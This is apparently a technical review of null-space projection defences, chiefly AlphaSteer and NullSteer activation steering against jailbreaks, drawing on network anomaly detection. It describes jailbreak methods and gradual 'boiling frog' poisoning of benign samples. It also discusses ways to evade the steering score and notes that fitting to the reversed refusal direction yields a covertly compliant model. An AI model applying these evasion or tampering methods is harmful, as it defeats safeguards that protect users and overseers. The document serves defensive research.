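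### Sensitivity to the cutoff

These results came from data that the researchers knew well. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, ran the original group's code on a new week of data from Abilene and from Geant, a European research network. They measured how spread out the traffic's addresses and ports were, rather than its volume, and inspected a large share of the alarms by hand.

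The share of alarms that were false depended heavily on how many components they removed. When they grouped Geant's traffic by the router where it entered, this share ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% as the number of components went from two to six. When they grouped it by incoming link, going from six components to eight raised the share from 9.2% to 31.6%. The three-standard-deviation rule didn't find the best setting in any of the three cases they report:

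| Data | Components removed under the rule | Best number found by testing |
|---|---|---|
| Geant, by entry router | 2 | 3 |
| Abilene, by entry router | 0 | 2 |
| Abilene, by pair of end points | 1 | 5 |

At best, other standard rules came within one or two components of the best value, which was often not close enough. Keeping enough components to capture a set share of the variance would not have helped either. On Abilene's incoming links, the eigenvalues fell sharply after the first few components, but those few captured less than half of the variance, and reaching 90% took at least 95 components.

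These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Ringberg and colleagues counted alarms on very small flows as false because operators would not care about them. They also suspected that some alarms identified the right time for an anomaly but the wrong flow. They examined only what the monitor flagged, so they could not measure how many anomalies it missed.

*Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, a 2009 reply, investigated the cause of this sensitivity using a modified monitor that uses several measurements from a single router. According to Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, the reply traced it to correlation over time, which the original monitor ignores because it treats each interval separately. A sample of unrelated prompts has no time order, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, and a language model defence may be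 less sensitive to its cutoff.

### Contaminated and poisoned samples

Ringberg and colleagues also found that a large anomaly in the sample can distort the subspace estimated from it. On 15 November 2005, Geant had several outages, during which only two of its 23 routers carried any traffic. In one outage, 75 of 77 incoming links carried nothing, yet the monitor flagged fewer than 13% of the links. The outage accounted for so much of the week's variance that its direction became one of the leading components, and the monitor treated it as normal. Ringberg and colleagues recommend removing large anomalies before estimating the subspace, but warn that medium-sized ones could pass such a filter and still distort the subspace.

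An attacker can cause this contamination on purpose. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied an attacker who plans a denial-of-service attack along one flow and knows that the operator re-estimates the normal subspace every week. Beforehand, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same flow. This raises the flow's variance and rotates the normal subspace toward that flow, so less of the later attack appears in the remainder.

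Nelson's dissertation, which describes the study in detail, compares attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The least informed attacker adds chaff at random times. A better-informed attacker watches a single link and adds more chaff when its traffic is already high, which increases the variance further. The strongest attacker knows all traffic on the network, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Under some simplifying assumptions, even this attacker does best by adding chaff only along the flow it plans to attack, so knowing the whole network helps less than one might expect. With moderate amounts of chaff, the monitor did little better than chance.

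An attacker can also add chaff over many weeks, starting with a little and increasing the amount each week, which Nelson calls a boiling frog attack. Before each re-estimation, the simulated operator discarded everything the monitor had flagged, but the small early amounts of chaff passed as normal and made the next, larger amount look normal too. When the chaff grew by 5% or 15% a week, the monitor's miss rate rose significantly within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

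Rubinstein and colleagues' replacement, also called Antidote, looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation rather than a large variance. Variance squares each deviation, so a few extreme points can dominate it. The median absolute deviation is the median of the values' distances from their own median, and an attacker can't make it arbitrarily large by corrupting less than half of the data. If an attacker controls 1% of the sample in the three-dimensional example above and places those points at 50 on the quiet axis, the standard deviation there rises from 0.5 to 5, as large as on the framing axis, while the median absolute deviation rises by about 1%.

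Antidote also sets its threshold from a distribution with longer tails. With 10% chaff it lost only a little accuracy, while the original monitor degraded badly. Without chaff the two performed about equally well. Antidote needs more computation because its robust version of principal components relies on an approximate search over directions, while the ordinary version has an exact solution. The search is manageable for a few dozen links but would be much slower for an activation with thousands of dimensions.

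### Collapsing known classes to points

*Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection* (Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues, 2013) uses several kinds of normal data, whereas the traffic monitor has one. Its system learns a few classes of object, such as lemons, vases and bonsai trees, and has to recognise when a new image shows something else.

Null space methods for novelty detection look for directions along which the training images within each class don't differ but the class averages do. The Fisher discriminant, the ratio of between-class to within-class spread, is therefore infinite along these directions. With C classes, there are C − 1 of them. After projection, every training image of a lemon lands on one point and every training image of a vase on another. The novelty score of a new image is the distance from its projection to the nearest of these points.

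An exact collapse is possible only if there are no more training images than dimensions and no image is a linear combination of the others. Bodesheim and colleagues meet this condition with a kernel, a function that compares images as if they lay in a space with many more dimensions. The zero spread is therefore partly an artefact of having few images, like the misleading zero eigenvalues of a small prompt sample, and new images of lemons land near the lemon point but not exactly on it.

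The tests used five or ten known classes from two image collections and scored the method by the area under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. With five known classes, its median score was about 73% on Caltech-256 and 68% on ImageNet, compared with 66% and 62% for the best of the other methods. The lead was consistent, but known and new objects still overlapped a lot, even at the best score.

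The lead also disappeared when there was only one known class, and all the methods performed about the same. That case is the closest to a defence that treats all benign prompts as a single group. With one class, C − 1 is zero, so Bodesheim and colleagues had to invent a contrast, for instance by separating the class from the origin. Their result suggests that much of the projection's advantage comes from labels that divide the normal data into classes. A defender could label benign prompts in the same way, as coding, fiction, medical questions and so on.

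### Removing content from images

The variation to be removed can come from somewhere other than a sample of normal cases. *NS-Net* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) detects AI-generated images with CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. These vectors mostly record what a picture shows, which is little help in telling whether a camera or a model produced it. On a two-dimensional map of CLIP's vectors, real and generated images separated clearly when they showed unrelated things, but mixed when the generated images came from descriptions of the real ones.

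NS-Net therefore treats content as the variation to remove. A captioning model describes the image, CLIP turns the description into text features, and the system projects the image's vector onto the null space of these features. To check that this removes content, Yan and colleagues had CLIP sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories before and after the projection. Accuracy fell from 72.04% to 15.36%, but guessing would give 0.1%, so some content remains. The full system improved detection accuracy by 5.0% over the best earlier detector on images from 47 generators. It also retrains part of CLIP and selects informative patches of each image, so the projection may account for only some of this gain.

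An image's content is analogous to a jailbreak's story, and the generator's traces to its harmful intent, but the analogy is imperfect. Removing an image's content can leave the traces intact because they are not part of what the picture shows. Harmful intent, however, is part of what a prompt means, so a projection that removed meaning as thoroughly as NS-Net does would probably remove much of the intent too. This is why the language model defences remove only the meanings that vary among benign prompts.

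### Changing weights without disturbing old behaviour

Preservation starts from a different problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on one task after another tends to lose its earlier skills. Continual learning is the study of how to avoid this.

A layer multiplies an incoming activation h by a matrix of weights W. If training adds a change D to the weights, the output becomes Wh + Dh, so the layer's output is unchanged wherever Dh is zero. To make Dh zero on the old tasks, one can collect the activations from those tasks, compute the null-space projection matrix P as before, and use DP in place of D. The output is then Wh + D(Ph), and Ph is zero for every old activation. Preservation is therefore related to detection, because the weight change acts only on Ph, the remainder that a detector would measure.

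Orthogonal weights modification, or OWM, applies this constraint when a model learns a new task. According to Yan and colleagues, OWM projects each update onto the directions at right angles to the inputs of earlier tasks, so the developer doesn't have to train on the old examples again. Similarly, Adam-NSCL, from 2021, projects each update computed by Adam, a standard training algorithm, onto an approximate null space before applying it.

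The null space shrinks as tasks accumulate, because a direction has to be empty for all of them. If each task occupied 500 new directions in a layer with 4,096, only 96 would be left after eight tasks, and the model could learn little more. A looser cutoff frees up directions but allows some forgetting.

AlphaEdit uses the constraint to correct or add individual facts in a language model. It projects the weight change onto the null space of the knowledge that the developer wants to keep. According to Yan and colleagues, this substantially reduces interference over many successive edits. *BetaEdit* found that some interference still accumulates. AlphaSteer takes this constraint from AlphaEdit and applies it to a matrix that computes steering vectors.

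The new fact also needs a remainder of its own. The smaller that remainder is, the more the edit has to scale it up. As with steering, this also scales up any small remainders the old activations have. Like detection, editing therefore depends on the new case differing from the old ones in directions that the old ones hardly use.

### What carries over to language model defences

The traffic studies suggest that defenders should choose a new cutoff for each model and layer. The best number of components differed between two similar research networks, and even between two ways of grouping the same traffic. Sheng and colleagues found that a wide range of settings worked, which is encouraging, but they measured this on one model, with test prompts the defender already had. Future attacks may lie closer to the benign subspace, and the cutoff would matter more for those.

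The purity of the benign sample matters in a somewhat different way than it did for traffic, because a network attacker can send as much chaff as the links will carry, whereas someone who writes prompts can't set activations to arbitrary values. In the three-dimensional example, if 1% of the prompts in the benign sample were actually harmful, with a value of 3 on the quiet axis, the eigenvalue for that axis, divided by the number of prompts, would rise only from 0.25 to 0.34. The defender would still choose the right axis, but a threshold set to let 99.9% of the sample through would rise from about 1.6 to about 3.6, and both attacks in the example would pass. A few mislabelled prompts can therefore disable a detector while barely changing its subspace. A real model also has no clear gap between eigenvalues, so a small increase in variance could move directions near the cutoff into the benign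 subspace.

Keeping the benign sample up to date makes it harder to keep attackers' prompts out. Lakhina and colleagues needed to recompute their subspace only occasionally because traffic patterns were fairly stable from week to week. People find new uses for chat models all the time, so a defender would want to keep adding recent prompts to the sample. Updating can take little compute even for more complicated detectors. *Incremental Kernel Null Space Discriminant Analysis for Novelty Detection* (Liu et al., 2017) adds new examples to a null-space detector without recomputing it from scratch, with comparable accuracy. But if the sample is drawn from recent users, attackers can add their own prompts to it a little at a time, as in the boiling frog attack. A fixed, curated sample avoids this but slowly goes out of date.

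An outdated estimate of benign variation does more harm in a chat model than in network monitoring. A network operator wants to know about any unusual event, malicious or not, and can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, whereas a false alarm in a chat model means refusing a harmless request. The defence therefore also has to check the direction of what remains after benign variation is projected out, as the traffic monitor does to identify which flow caused an alarm.

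## AlphaSteer: refusal confined to the benign-invariant subspace

AlphaSteer projects benign variation out of an activation, then applies a regression fitted to malicious prompts to what remains. The regression uses the direction of this remainder to set how strongly AlphaSteer steers the model toward refusal. Sheng and colleagues released the first version in June 2025 and published the method at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

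### The steering rule

Ordinary steering toward refusal replaces an activation h with h + λr, where r is the refusal direction and λ is the steering strength, so it adds the same vector for every prompt. AlphaSteer makes the added vector depend on the activation. It replaces h with h + λΔh, where Δ is a d × d matrix that the defender computes in advance for each steered layer. Ideally, Δh would be zero for a harmless prompt and equal to r for a malicious one.

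To keep harmless prompts unaffected, Sheng and colleagues write Δ as the product AP, where P projects onto the approximate null space of the harmless sample and A can be any d × d matrix. Since Δh = A(Ph), the push depends only on the remainder Ph, so a prompt with no remainder gets no push, whatever A is. The defender can then choose A only for its effect on malicious prompts.

Sheng and colleagues computed both of the averages behind r from 720 malicious prompts, dropping refused prompts at random until the refused and answered groups were the same size. Because both groups are malicious, whatever marks a request as harmful should largely cancel, leaving mainly the difference between refusing and answering. This makes r suitable for causing refusal but probably a poor guide to whether a prompt is harmful, so detecting harm depends on Δ.

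### Fitting the matrix

To find A, the defender puts the last-token activations of n malicious prompts into the columns of a matrix M and builds a matrix R of the same shape with r in every column. The best A is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖APM − R‖² + α‖AP‖²

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. (The paper prints the objective without the squares, but its derivation uses them.)

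Each column of APM is the steering vector that one malicious prompt would get, before multiplication by λ. The first term measures how far these vectors are from r. The second term penalises large entries in AP, with weight α. The fit needs this penalty to avoid overfitting, because the subspace that P projects onto has more dimensions than there are malicious prompts. The penalty applies to AP rather than A because A only acts on activations that P has already projected.

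Setting the derivative to zero gives A(PMMᵀP + αP) = RMᵀP, and therefore:

A = RMᵀP(PMMᵀP + αP)⁺

PMMᵀP describes how the malicious remainders are spread, as HHᵀ did for the harmless activations. RMᵀP links those remainders to the target r. The ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and maps the rest to zero. An ordinary inverse doesn't exist here because P removes some directions completely.

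Sheng and colleagues generally set α to 10. If the squared components of the malicious remainders along one of their main directions add up to 10, the penalty halves the weight that the fit would otherwise give to that direction. The penalty barely affects directions with much larger totals, so it mostly suppresses those for which the malicious sample offers little evidence.

The sample of 2,000 malicious prompts consisted of the 720 above, 280 from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, and 1,000 from JailbreakV-28K, a benchmark of jailbreak attacks, so the fit draws on both blunt and disguised requests. Fitting took 90 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, while fine-tuning the model to refuse took 20 minutes with the same amount of data. The fine-tuned model refused 69% of attack prompts, compared with AlphaSteer's 92%, and its average score on four tests of harmless tasks fell by about ten points.

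When Sheng and colleagues replaced the linear regression with a small neural network, which is more flexible, the share of attacks refused rose slightly, from 91.9% to 93.4%, but the model answered only 64% of safe questions that sound alarming, down from 91%. They suspect overfitting. A matrix is also useful because halving the length of the remainder always halves the length of the push, which a neural network doesn't guarantee.

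### A single score for each activation

Every column of R is the same vector, and this makes the solution simpler than the notation suggests. R is r multiplied by a row of ones, so A must be r multiplied by some row of numbers, and so must Δ. That is, Δ = rwᵀ for a single list of weights w, and the steering rule becomes:

h + λ(wᵀh)r

AlphaSteer's steering vector therefore always points along r or directly against it. Only the score wᵀh varies between prompts, and it should be close to 1 for malicious prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones. The steering vector's length is the absolute value of this score times the length of r, so the length works as an implicit detector of malicious prompts.

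The formula for w is closely related to the Fisher discriminant. The vector w points along the average malicious remainder, with less weight on directions in which malicious remainders vary a lot. Unlike the Fisher discriminant, w uses only the spread of malicious prompts, after P has removed the main directions of harmless variation.

The three-dimensional example shows what P contributes. Suppose the defender fits the regression only to blunt harmful prompts at (0, −4, 3), with a negligible penalty. P keeps only the 3 on the quiet axis, so w is (0, 0, 1/3). The blunt prompt scores 1, and so does the wrapped jailbreak at (0, 4, 3). A harmless prompt one standard deviation out on the quiet axis scores about 0.17. Without P, w would be (0, −0.16, 0.12). The blunt prompt would still score 1, but the jailbreak would score −0.28, so the defence would push it away from refusal. A harmless prompt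 one standard deviation blunter than average would score 0.8. The regression uses no harmless prompts, so only P keeps their scores low.

Sheng and colleagues plotted the lengths of the steering vectors in their three models and found that they were much shorter for harmless prompts than for malicious ones. The gap widened in deeper layers and when they treated more directions as part of the null space. Based on these plots, they steered the middle layers of each model.

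The simplified form also matters for computation and interpretation. Sheng and colleagues count the defence's computation as one multiplication by a d × d matrix per layer, or about 17 million multiplications for each activation in Llama-3.1-8B. Storing r and w separately would cut this to about 8,000. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, describes AlphaSteer as considerably harder to interpret than a single gate value that a person can read for each token. But wᵀh is also a single value per token at each layer, although it is hard to say what the thousands of weights in w represent.

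### The attacks and the benchmarks

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew 100 harmful questions at random from a collection called AdvBench and disguised them with seven kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o then judged whether the model had refused. The table gives the percentage of attack prompts refused, without and with AlphaSteer:

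| Attack | How it works | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | tells the model to ignore ethical concerns | 92 → 100 | 25 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| AutoDAN | evolves a prompt with a genetic algorithm | 48 → 99 | 2 → 100 | 5 → 98 |
| Cipher | puts the request in code | 0 → 63 | 1 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| GCG | adds tokens found by optimisation | 58 → 97 | 22 → 100 | 75 → 100 |
| Jailbroken | uses hand-made tricks such as Base64 encoding | 75 → 92 | 71 → 95 | 68 → 99 |
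| PAIR | refines the prompt over repeated attempts | 45 → 98 | 19 → 88 | 17 → 91 |
| ReNeLLM | hides the request in a task such as editing a table | 28 → 100 | 4 → 98 | 8 → 99 |
| Reported average | | 48.0 → 91.9 | 20.6 → 97.3 | 24.7 → 98.2 |

(The seven Llama figures actually average 49.4 and 92.7, so the reported averages are slightly off. The appendix gives 49.4 for the undefended model.)

The data used to fit the matrix included none of the seven attack types and none of the 100 test questions. Word overlap between training and test prompts was low, with an average BLEU score of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, 420 of the malicious training prompts also came from AdvBench, so the underlying requests were probably similar in kind.

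Of the seven attacks, ReNeLLM is the closest to the wrapped jailbreaks that motivate the projection. In one example, the user asks for improvements to some Python code, and a comment in the code describes a fake online store that steals customers' credit card details. Without a defense, Llama wrote the code. Its activation lay on the border between the harmless and malicious clusters. AlphaSteer moved the activation toward refusal, and the model declined. For a question about how to wrap a present neatly, AlphaSteer barely moved the activation, and the reported part of the answer did not change.

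Four benchmarks measured whether the models still worked on harmless tasks:

- XSTest, the collection of safe questions that sound alarming, has 250 of them. The score is the share that the model answers.
- AlpacaEval has a wide range of ordinary instructions, and an automatic judge compares the model's answers with reference answers. Each undefended model scores exactly 50%, which suggests that its own answers served as the reference.
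- MATH here means a set of 500 hard competition problems.
- GSM8K has 8,500 grade-school maths problems that take several steps to solve.

Sheng and colleagues sampled 100 problems from each of the two maths benchmarks. Their utility score is the plain average of the four results.

### Results

The next table compares AlphaSteer with the other defences that Sheng and colleagues ran. Each cell gives the average percentage of attack prompts refused, followed by the utility score:

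| Defence | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Refusal direction added to every prompt | 100 / 29.1 | 100 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.9 / 64.0 | 47.1 / 63.9 | 43.9 / 53.4 |
| Surgical | 82.8 / 59.3 | 80.3 / 53.5 | 42.1 / 59.2 |
| CAST | 80.6 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| Circuit Breaker | 84.4 / 43.6 | 86.6 / 33.9 | 70.1 / 58.4 |
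| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

Jailbreak Antidote shifts a small part of each activation along a safety direction, and Circuit Breaker retrains the model to disrupt activations that lead to harmful output. AlphaSteer refused more attacks than any method except the plain refusal direction, and it had the highest utility of any defence on all three models. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* reports a worse trade-off for AlphaSteer than for its own method on the three models it compared, especially Qwen.

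AlphaSteer changes utility only slightly. On XSTest, it lowered the share of questions answered by 1.2 points on Llama, 1.6 on Qwen and 2.8 on Gemma, which is three, four and seven questions out of 250. On GSM8K, Llama got three more problems right with the defence, which is probably chance. A sample of 100 problems can rule out a collapse in maths ability but not a drop of two or three points. AlphaSteer also doesn't reduce the over-refusal a model already has, and Gemma declined 18% of the XSTest questions before steering.

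The attack results depend more on the judge. GPT-4o counted a defence as successful only if the model explicitly refused, which undefended Llama did in 48% of its replies. Llama Guard 3, a smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated 71% of those replies safe, and 99.3% of the replies with AlphaSteer. Most of the disagreement over the undefended model came from the Cipher attack, where GPT-4o found no refusals and Llama Guard rated every reply safe.

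Sheng and colleagues consider Llama Guard mistaken about these replies. But in their example, the model responds to an encoded harmful request with vague advice about strong passwords and encryption that would not help an attacker. So part of AlphaSteer's measured gain probably comes from replacing useless answers with refusals. Counting such answers as failures makes the undefended models look more dangerous than they were. AlphaSteer still beat the four rival defences on Llama when Llama Guard judged the replies. The best of the four, Jailbreak Antidote, reached 94.3%.

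### Why CAST failed on maths

CAST (conditional activation steering) decides separately for each prompt whether to add a refusal vector. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) extracts a condition vector, the main direction along which harmful and harmless example prompts differ at a given layer. The system measures the cosine similarity between a new activation and its projection onto this vector, and adds the refusal vector at full strength if the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold. A search finds the layer, threshold and direction of comparison (above or below) that best separate the examples.

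In its original tests, CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, models with CAST also kept most of their XSTest scores, with Llama at 90%, but all three models got every problem wrong on both maths benchmarks.

The appendix to the AlphaSteer paper traces this to the threshold. On Llama, the condition fires when the similarity is low, as it was for most maths problems. A low similarity means that the activation barely aligns with the condition vector, positively or negatively, so an unfamiliar kind of harmless prompt can easily fall below the threshold. Lee and colleagues would not have noticed this, because both their harmless examples and their harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Sheng and colleagues don't report whether adding maths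 problems to CAST's harmless examples would have fixed it.

Removing the 900 maths problems from AlphaSteer's harmless sample lowered its score by at most four points on either maths benchmark, so their presence can't explain the gap with CAST. The gap is more likely to arise because AlphaSteer compares a prompt with thousands of harmless ones along about 1,600 directions, while CAST uses one direction and one threshold. CAST's mistakes also have a larger effect, because a prompt just past the threshold gets the full push, whereas AlphaSteer would give a prompt with a score of 0.2 only a fifth of it.

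### Surgical as a baseline

The comparison with Surgical is less direct because *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) aims to solve the opposite problem, models refusing safe questions. The method averages the activations of harmless prompts that sound harmful and subtracts the average for ordinary harmless prompts. Removing this false refusal vector from Llama-2-7B also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore corrected the vector by removing the part that lay along the true refusal direction. With the corrected vector, compliance with harmful requests was 3.1%, while the share of difficult safe questions that the model answered rose from 14.8% to 65.6%.

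They also tried adding the true refusal vector to make the model safer, but found that this lowered its general abilities. They recommended removing vectors rather than adding them.

Sheng and colleagues used Surgical's corrected vector to steer models against jailbreaks. On Llama it raised the share of attacks refused from 48.0% to 82.8%, but the share of XSTest questions answered fell from 92.4% to 62.0%. On Gemma it did roughly what its designers intended, raising the XSTest score from 82.0% to 87.6%, but the model refused only 42.1% of attacks. These results are some evidence that a better fixed vector can't replace steering that depends on the prompt. They are weak evidence about Surgical itself, which was never meant as a jailbreak defence.

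### The cutoff and the steering strength

The eigenvalues of HHᵀ fall steeply and soon approach zero, and Llama's average results in the cutoff tests above were almost the same at 30% and 60%. But the results differed widely between attacks. When the smallest 10% of eigenvalues were treated as zero, Llama refused every AIM prompt but only 63% of ReNeLLM prompts. It refused 96% of the ReNeLLM prompts at 30% and all of them at 60%. So the evidence of harmful intent in these wrapped requests seems to lie partly in directions where harmless prompts vary somewhat, and a strict definition of the null space would discard some of it.

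Getting Llama to refuse Cipher prompts consistently required an even larger null space. It refused 63% of them at the usual 60% setting and 98% at 90%, but at 90% the utility score had fallen by about four points.

The 99% setting gave the highest or joint-highest refusal rate for all seven attacks but the lowest utility score. The benign subspace is so small at this setting that the projection is almost removed. Llama still answered 78% of the XSTest questions, compared with 4% with the plain refusal direction, but it scored 33% on GSM8K, compared with 65% with that direction. The regression can therefore distinguish safe questions from attacks to some extent with hardly any help from P. It did much worse on maths, which is less like anything in the malicious sample, and there the method relied mostly on P to preserve performance.

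Sheng and colleagues set the steering strength λ to 0.5 for Llama, 0.45 for Qwen and 0.14 for Gemma. They found that raising it toward these values increased refusals of attacks while utility stayed flat. But refusals can rise abruptly. On one version of FlipAttack, which flips characters or words in the request, Llama refused none of the prompts at a strength of 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5. By contrast, it refused 99% of prompts from AdvPrompter, which adds a fluent suffix written by another model, at a strength of only 0.1. An attack that produced slightly lower scores than FlipAttack could therefore get through at the default setting, even though the defence had partly detected it.

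### Harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks

XSTest is the only one of the four benchmarks whose harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones in wording. *XSTest* (2023) attributes excessive refusal to lexical overfitting, in which models react too strongly to certain words and phrases. Its questions are a good test of whether AlphaSteer confuses killing the lights with killing a person. However, the harmless sample may have covered similar questions, because about 4,000 of its prompts came from Coconot, a dataset from research on when models should decline a request.

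None of the benchmarks contains harmless requests in a jailbreak format, such as an innocent question in Base64 or a harmless program in ReNeLLM's template. Half of the malicious training prompts came from a jailbreak benchmark, while the harmless sample consisted of general instructions, Coconot prompts and maths problems. The regression could therefore have learned to recognise the format rather than harmful intent. If it did, AlphaSteer would still refuse attacks as often as reported, but would also refuse harmless prompts in the same format.

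With AlphaSteer, Qwen went from refusing 1% of Cipher prompts, which encode the harmful request, to refusing all of them. The projected activation may carry the harmful meaning of the coded text, or coded text may simply be unlike anything in the harmless sample. Running each attack's template on harmless questions would distinguish the two explanations without any new training.

### Larger models and attackers who know the defence

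Beyond the three main models, Sheng and colleagues tested only smaller ones. The average refusal rate across six sets of attack prompts rose from 58.3% to 97.6% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 62.9% to 94.1% on a 3-billion-parameter one. Utility scores fell by 1.8 and 0.6 points, respectively. They say they don't know how well the method works on larger models or on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

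Larger models usually have longer activation vectors, which makes the projection harder to estimate. A sample of 14,000 harmless prompts is 3.4 times the dimension of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, but would be only 1.7 times the dimension if it doubled. Utility dropped a lot when Sheng and colleagues cut the sample below the number of dimensions, so a defender with a larger model would probably need many more prompts. Doubling the dimension would also require about eight times as much computation to find the eigenvectors, but this is done only once and still takes little computation compared with training.

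The appendix tests one attack, GCG, with full access to the steered model. GCG searches for a string of extra tokens that makes a compliant answer more likely. After 200 steps on Llama, the undefended model refused 57.5% of prompts, compared with 79.5% for the model with the plain refusal direction and 95.5% for the model with AlphaSteer. GCG also made the least progress on its own objective against AlphaSteer. Sheng and colleagues argue that varying the steering with the prompt gives the attacker a more complicated problem to solve.

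This may not have been a hard test. If the defender adds r to every prompt, the attacker always has to overcome the full push. With AlphaSteer, the attacker can also look for wording that lowers the score wᵀh at the steered layers and so removes the push. It is therefore surprising that AlphaSteer held up better. The two defences may have run at different strengths, or 200 steps may have been too few for GCG to find this weakness. The failure of an attack that targets the score directly would be stronger evidence than GCG's slow progress. Such an attack could add wᵀh to the quantity that GCG minimises, but Sheng and colleagues don't report trying this.

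An attacker without access to the model's internals could still try many wrappers and keep the ones that work. PAIR refines its prompts this way, and they had the lowest refusal rates on both Qwen (88%) and Gemma (91%). Sheng and colleagues describe a test against an informed attacker only for GCG, so it is unclear how well PAIR would work if it could learn from the defended model's refusals.

Someone who controls the model could reverse the method. Sheng and colleagues point out that fitting the regression to −r would produce a matrix that pushes malicious prompts toward compliance. Harmless prompts would still get almost no push, so the tampered model would look normal in everyday use.

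## NullSteer: the same constraint for models that read images

NullSteer applies AlphaSteer's constraint to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Xingyu Zhu and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*. Attackers can control a model's activations more finely with an image than with text, and images also change how activations vary across benign inputs.

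### What an image changes

A vision-language model converts an image into a series of vectors called visual tokens, combines them with the text tokens, and runs both through an ordinary language model. The last-token activation therefore depends on both the image and the text.

An attacker using text has to replace whole tokens, but one using an image can slightly change every colour value, and a 224 by 224 pixel image has about 150,000 of them. With access to the model's weights, the attacker can calculate how a small change in each value would affect the probability of a compliant answer, then adjust all the values at once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step many times and trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit. A limit of 16/255 means no colour value can change by more than 16 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

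In the main attacks on NullSteer, the attacker adds noise to an ordinary photograph and states the harmful request plainly in the text. The noise serves the same purpose as the story in a wrapped jailbreak. Other attacks put the harmful content in the image, for example by showing a bomb and asking how to make "this product".

Images can weaken refusal even without optimised noise. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained linear classifiers on the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to separate safe from unsafe requests. In the middle layers, accuracy was about 90% for text alone and about 65% for requests with images. Classifiers trained on text labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests with images as safe.

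Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, studied three newer models that also accept audio. Images and audio moved activations along what they call a drift direction. The further an activation moved, the harder it was to tell refused harmful requests from answered ones along the refusal direction, and the more often attacks succeeded. Subtracting the drift generally lowered the attack success rate, so the drift is at least partly a cause of the attacks' success. The effect of images varies by model. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), attaching an uninformative image made three models refuse more readily and two less readily, and made no difference to three others.

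Images probably cause much of the same drift in benign prompts as in harmful ones. If a defender estimated the benign subspace from text alone, the projection would not remove this drift, and the defence could steer every prompt that came with an image. Zhu and colleagues use benign image-text pairs, which should put most of the drift inside the benign subspace, where the projection removes it. But the projection can't restore a difference that the image has erased. If an image shrinks a request's harmful component from 3 to 1, at most 1 is left after projection.

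### A second target for the regression

NullSteer keeps AlphaSteer's steering rule, h + λAPh, and fits A by a similar regression on malicious activations, but it changes the targets. In AlphaSteer, every column of R is the same refusal direction. Zhu and colleagues describe each column in NullSteer as the activation recorded when the model refuses a query about the same adversarial image. The columns can therefore differ, and so can the steering direction.

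The second target, V, comes from ASTRA, an earlier defence described in *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024). To isolate the part of an adversarial image that causes the jailbreak, Wang, Wang and Zhang masked random sets of visual tokens 96 times and recorded how likely the model was each time to begin its answer with "Sure". They fitted a linear model to these results to score each token, then masked the 15 highest-scoring tokens and subtracted the resulting activation from the original. The difference approximates what those tokens contribute to the jailbreak.

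ASTRA averages these differences into one vector. While the model writes its answer, ASTRA subtracts that vector from activations that point the same way, in proportion to how closely they align with it. Vectors derived from text worked less well. With a limit of 16/255, attacks on Qwen2-VL succeeded 68.2% of the time when the vector was built from textual jailbreak templates, compared with 67.3% with no defense.

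NullSteer instead puts the differences, one per malicious sample, into the columns of V, and chooses A to minimise:

‖APM − R‖² + α‖AP‖² + β‖APM − V‖²

The first two terms are AlphaSteer's. According to Zhu and colleagues, the third discourages steering along jailbreak-related directions. As printed, it encourages such steering, because the sum gets smaller as the steering vectors, APM, approach V, which points toward the jailbreak. Replacing V with −V would match the description. The implementation may use −V, since a version with the V term and no R term still cut attack success sharply, which is hard to explain if the V term pushed activations toward the jailbreak.

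The printed solution doesn't exactly minimise the printed objective either. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

A = (R + βV)MᵀP((1 + β)PMMᵀP + αP)⁺

The paper has PMMᵀP + (α + β)P inside the brackets, which moves β from the data term to the penalty term. Where the malicious remainders are large, the exact solution steers toward (R + βV)/(1 + β), while the published one steers toward R + βV, which is 1 + β times as long. Tuning λ can largely compensate for this. Neither problem affects the protection of benign prompts, which depends only on P.

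The second target adds little. Against unconstrained noise on MiniGPT-4, attack success was 8.36% with R alone, 8.57% with V alone and 7.32% with both. The test has 110 prompts, so the gain over R alone is about one prompt.

### Results against ASTRA

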